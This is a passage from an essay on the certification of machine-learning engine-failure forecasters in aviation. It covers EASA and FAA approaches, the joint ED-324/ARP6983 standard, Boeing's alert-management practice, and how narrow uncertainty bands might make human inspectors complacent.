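EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning for the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept machine-learning components only if they contain nothing at level A or B. Forecasting software on an airline's own computers doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, which was built for equipment such as flight controls. EASA planned to develop a separate risk assessment for fields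 that lack one, including maintenance.

A more recent paper, EASA (2026), distinguishes between adding to an inspection and replacing it. Written for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it discusses tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. On this principle, a planner who uses a band to choose extra inspections might need little formal approval, while one who uses it to cancel inspections would need much more.

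The binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposal, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act, in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its planned date, but it had not appeared by September. In June, EASA (2026) also proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

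### American practice and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say it plans to start with low-criticality advisory functions and expand as confidence grows. The first approvals will go to "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, not to models that keep learning in service. An LSTM trained on past failures and then frozen would qualify as learned.

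One early project was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, and the pilot can always ignore the advice. To start the process, it described the network, the conditions it was meant for, the training data, and the test results for accuracy and reliability, but did not include an uncertainty band.

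The altitude network is also much easier to check than a failure forecaster. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of test flights. To check a forecast of remaining useful life, they need a machine that has failed. The project is therefore a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it offers little help in gathering evidence that a failure forecaster is reliable.

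European and American engineers are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only models trained offline on labelled examples, up to level C. The standard applies to aircraft and air-traffic systems, so it would not seem to cover a forecaster in an airline's maintenance office.

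The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A planner who trusts only some of a network's forecasts needs a less absolute standard. One way to reconcile the two would be to qualify the network together with its referral rule, and test whether the combination lets through few enough late forecasts, which raises the issue of the 3,750 engines again.

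The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, which matter a great deal if a person is to act on the band. A separate report on them is in preparation. The standard was due in June 2026, but in late October the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

### Alerts in service

Predictive maintenance is already common, though these rules are still taking shape. In *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges*, Batey (2026) reports from an industry conference that the overwhelming majority of business-aviation customers use the predictive maintenance their manufacturers offer. Operators often receive the output as an alert about one component, which someone then accepts or rejects.

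In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe how the company manages thousands of such alerts. Each new alert goes through a trial on live data and then a settling-in period, in which the team compares the number of alerts with what it expected. After that, the team judges an alert mainly by how operators respond. It considers the alert successful if they usually accept it and complete the work, and poor if they often reject it or let it expire. Before concluding that an alert is poor, the team looks for other explanations, such as missing data or a shortage of spare parts. It also recommends setting limits early for drift in machine-learning models, and retiring alerts that no longer work, because obsolete ones cause fatigue and distrust.

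Alerts for rare failures can tire users because most of the alerts are false. Suppose an engine is about to fail in ten of every 10,000 checks, and an alert catches 95% of these cases but also goes off in 5% of checks on healthy engines. Every 10,000 checks will then produce, on average, 9.5 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so only about one alert in 54 is correct. A rule that refers every forecast with a wide band to an inspector could cause the same fatigue.

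Measuring operators' responses is a practical way to find false alerts, but it is much less suited to finding dangerous forecasts. If the network forecasts an engine's failure too late and gives a narrow band, there is no alert for operators to reject. To find those misses, the team has to calculate recall, the share of failures that an alert preceded. This takes more work, and Sindewald and colleagues reserve it mainly for the alerts with the poorest responses, so an alert that operators like could miss failures for some time.

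One of their examples shows how quickly the evidence can go out of date. A valve that regulates the temperature of air drawn from the engines became a leading cause of disruption to 737 MAX schedules, usually because a seal tore. Boeing built an alert for early signs of a tear, first using recorded flight data that took a day or two to arrive and later using an onboard system. The supplier then modified the valve, and failures fell sharply. The old alerts are obsolete on modified valves. Operators want new ones, but how the modified valves fail is less clear. A recurrent network trained on torn seals would have the same problem, and its bands might well stay narrow.

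Sindewald and colleagues don't mention uncertainty bands or Bayesian models. Manufacturers may use them without publishing the details, in which case operators can't learn from the manufacturers' experience.

People generally make the final decision. In EASA's corrosion example, the system at first only informs the maintenance engineer, who also has to consider hangar space, access and other work due on the aircraft. The engineer can order an inspection the system didn't request, or refuse one it did. EASA notes that a later version could schedule inspections automatically, if planners could set those practical matters aside.

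### When a narrow band discourages checking

Keeping a person in charge makes relying on the forecast safer only if that person still checks it. A wide band helps by giving a planner a specific reason to doubt a forecast that otherwise looks ordinary, and evidence to show a manager who wants the aircraft back in service. The wide bands on the N-CMAPSS engines with fan wear were justified warnings.

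A narrow band may instead lead people to check less carefully. EASA raises this risk for software that searches thermal images for damage, where inspectors who trust the system may look less thoroughly at a spot it has classified as sound. Speakers at an operators' conference in November 2026 had seen the same habit with AI in general. In AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive says users double-check the answers at first, then "get a little bit lazy because it's always right". He wouldn't use AI for tasks that have to be right every time.

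The harm could outweigh the benefit even with a good forecaster. Suppose 1,000 engines are close to failure, and inspectors working without forecasts would find 990 of them. With forecasts, the network gives a short forecast or a wide band for 980 of the 1,000, and inspectors find the fault in all 980. The other 20 have long forecasts with narrow bands.

| How inspectors treat the 20 engines | Engines missed |
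|---|---|
| Check them as carefully as before | Almost none |
| Skip half of them | About 10 |
| Skip all of them | 20 |

Without the forecasts, inspectors would have missed ten failing engines. So a network that flags 98% of failing engines makes the fleet less safe if inspectors skip more than about half of those it misses. The missed engines may also be the ones with unfamiliar wear, for which most of the bands in the N-CMAPSS benchmark failed to widen.

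Little is known about how planners respond to a band. Participants in the *Getting a CLUE* user study predicted a model's behaviour rather than deciding whether to ground an aircraft. In the planning studies by Lee and Mitici and by Mitici and colleagues, a computer program used the bands, so the results can't show whether human planners would become complacent.

This question doesn't require thousands of failures, as the safety claim does. Researchers could give maintenance planners simulated engine records, showing half of them only the point forecast and the other half the band as well. Some of the forecasts would predict failure too late but have narrow bands. If the band raised the share of those engines that planners left in service from 10% to 20%, about 200 independent decisions in each group would probably be enough to detect the increase.

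How the system presents the band could matter as much as the band's accuracy. EASA describes two options for the corrosion system, a regular report on every aircraft or a warning when an area reaches a threshold. If planners saw only warnings, a wide band could still prompt an inspection, and no one would see a narrow band and take it as evidence that an engine was safe. The absence of a warning might also reassure them, so routine inspections would have to continue under either option.
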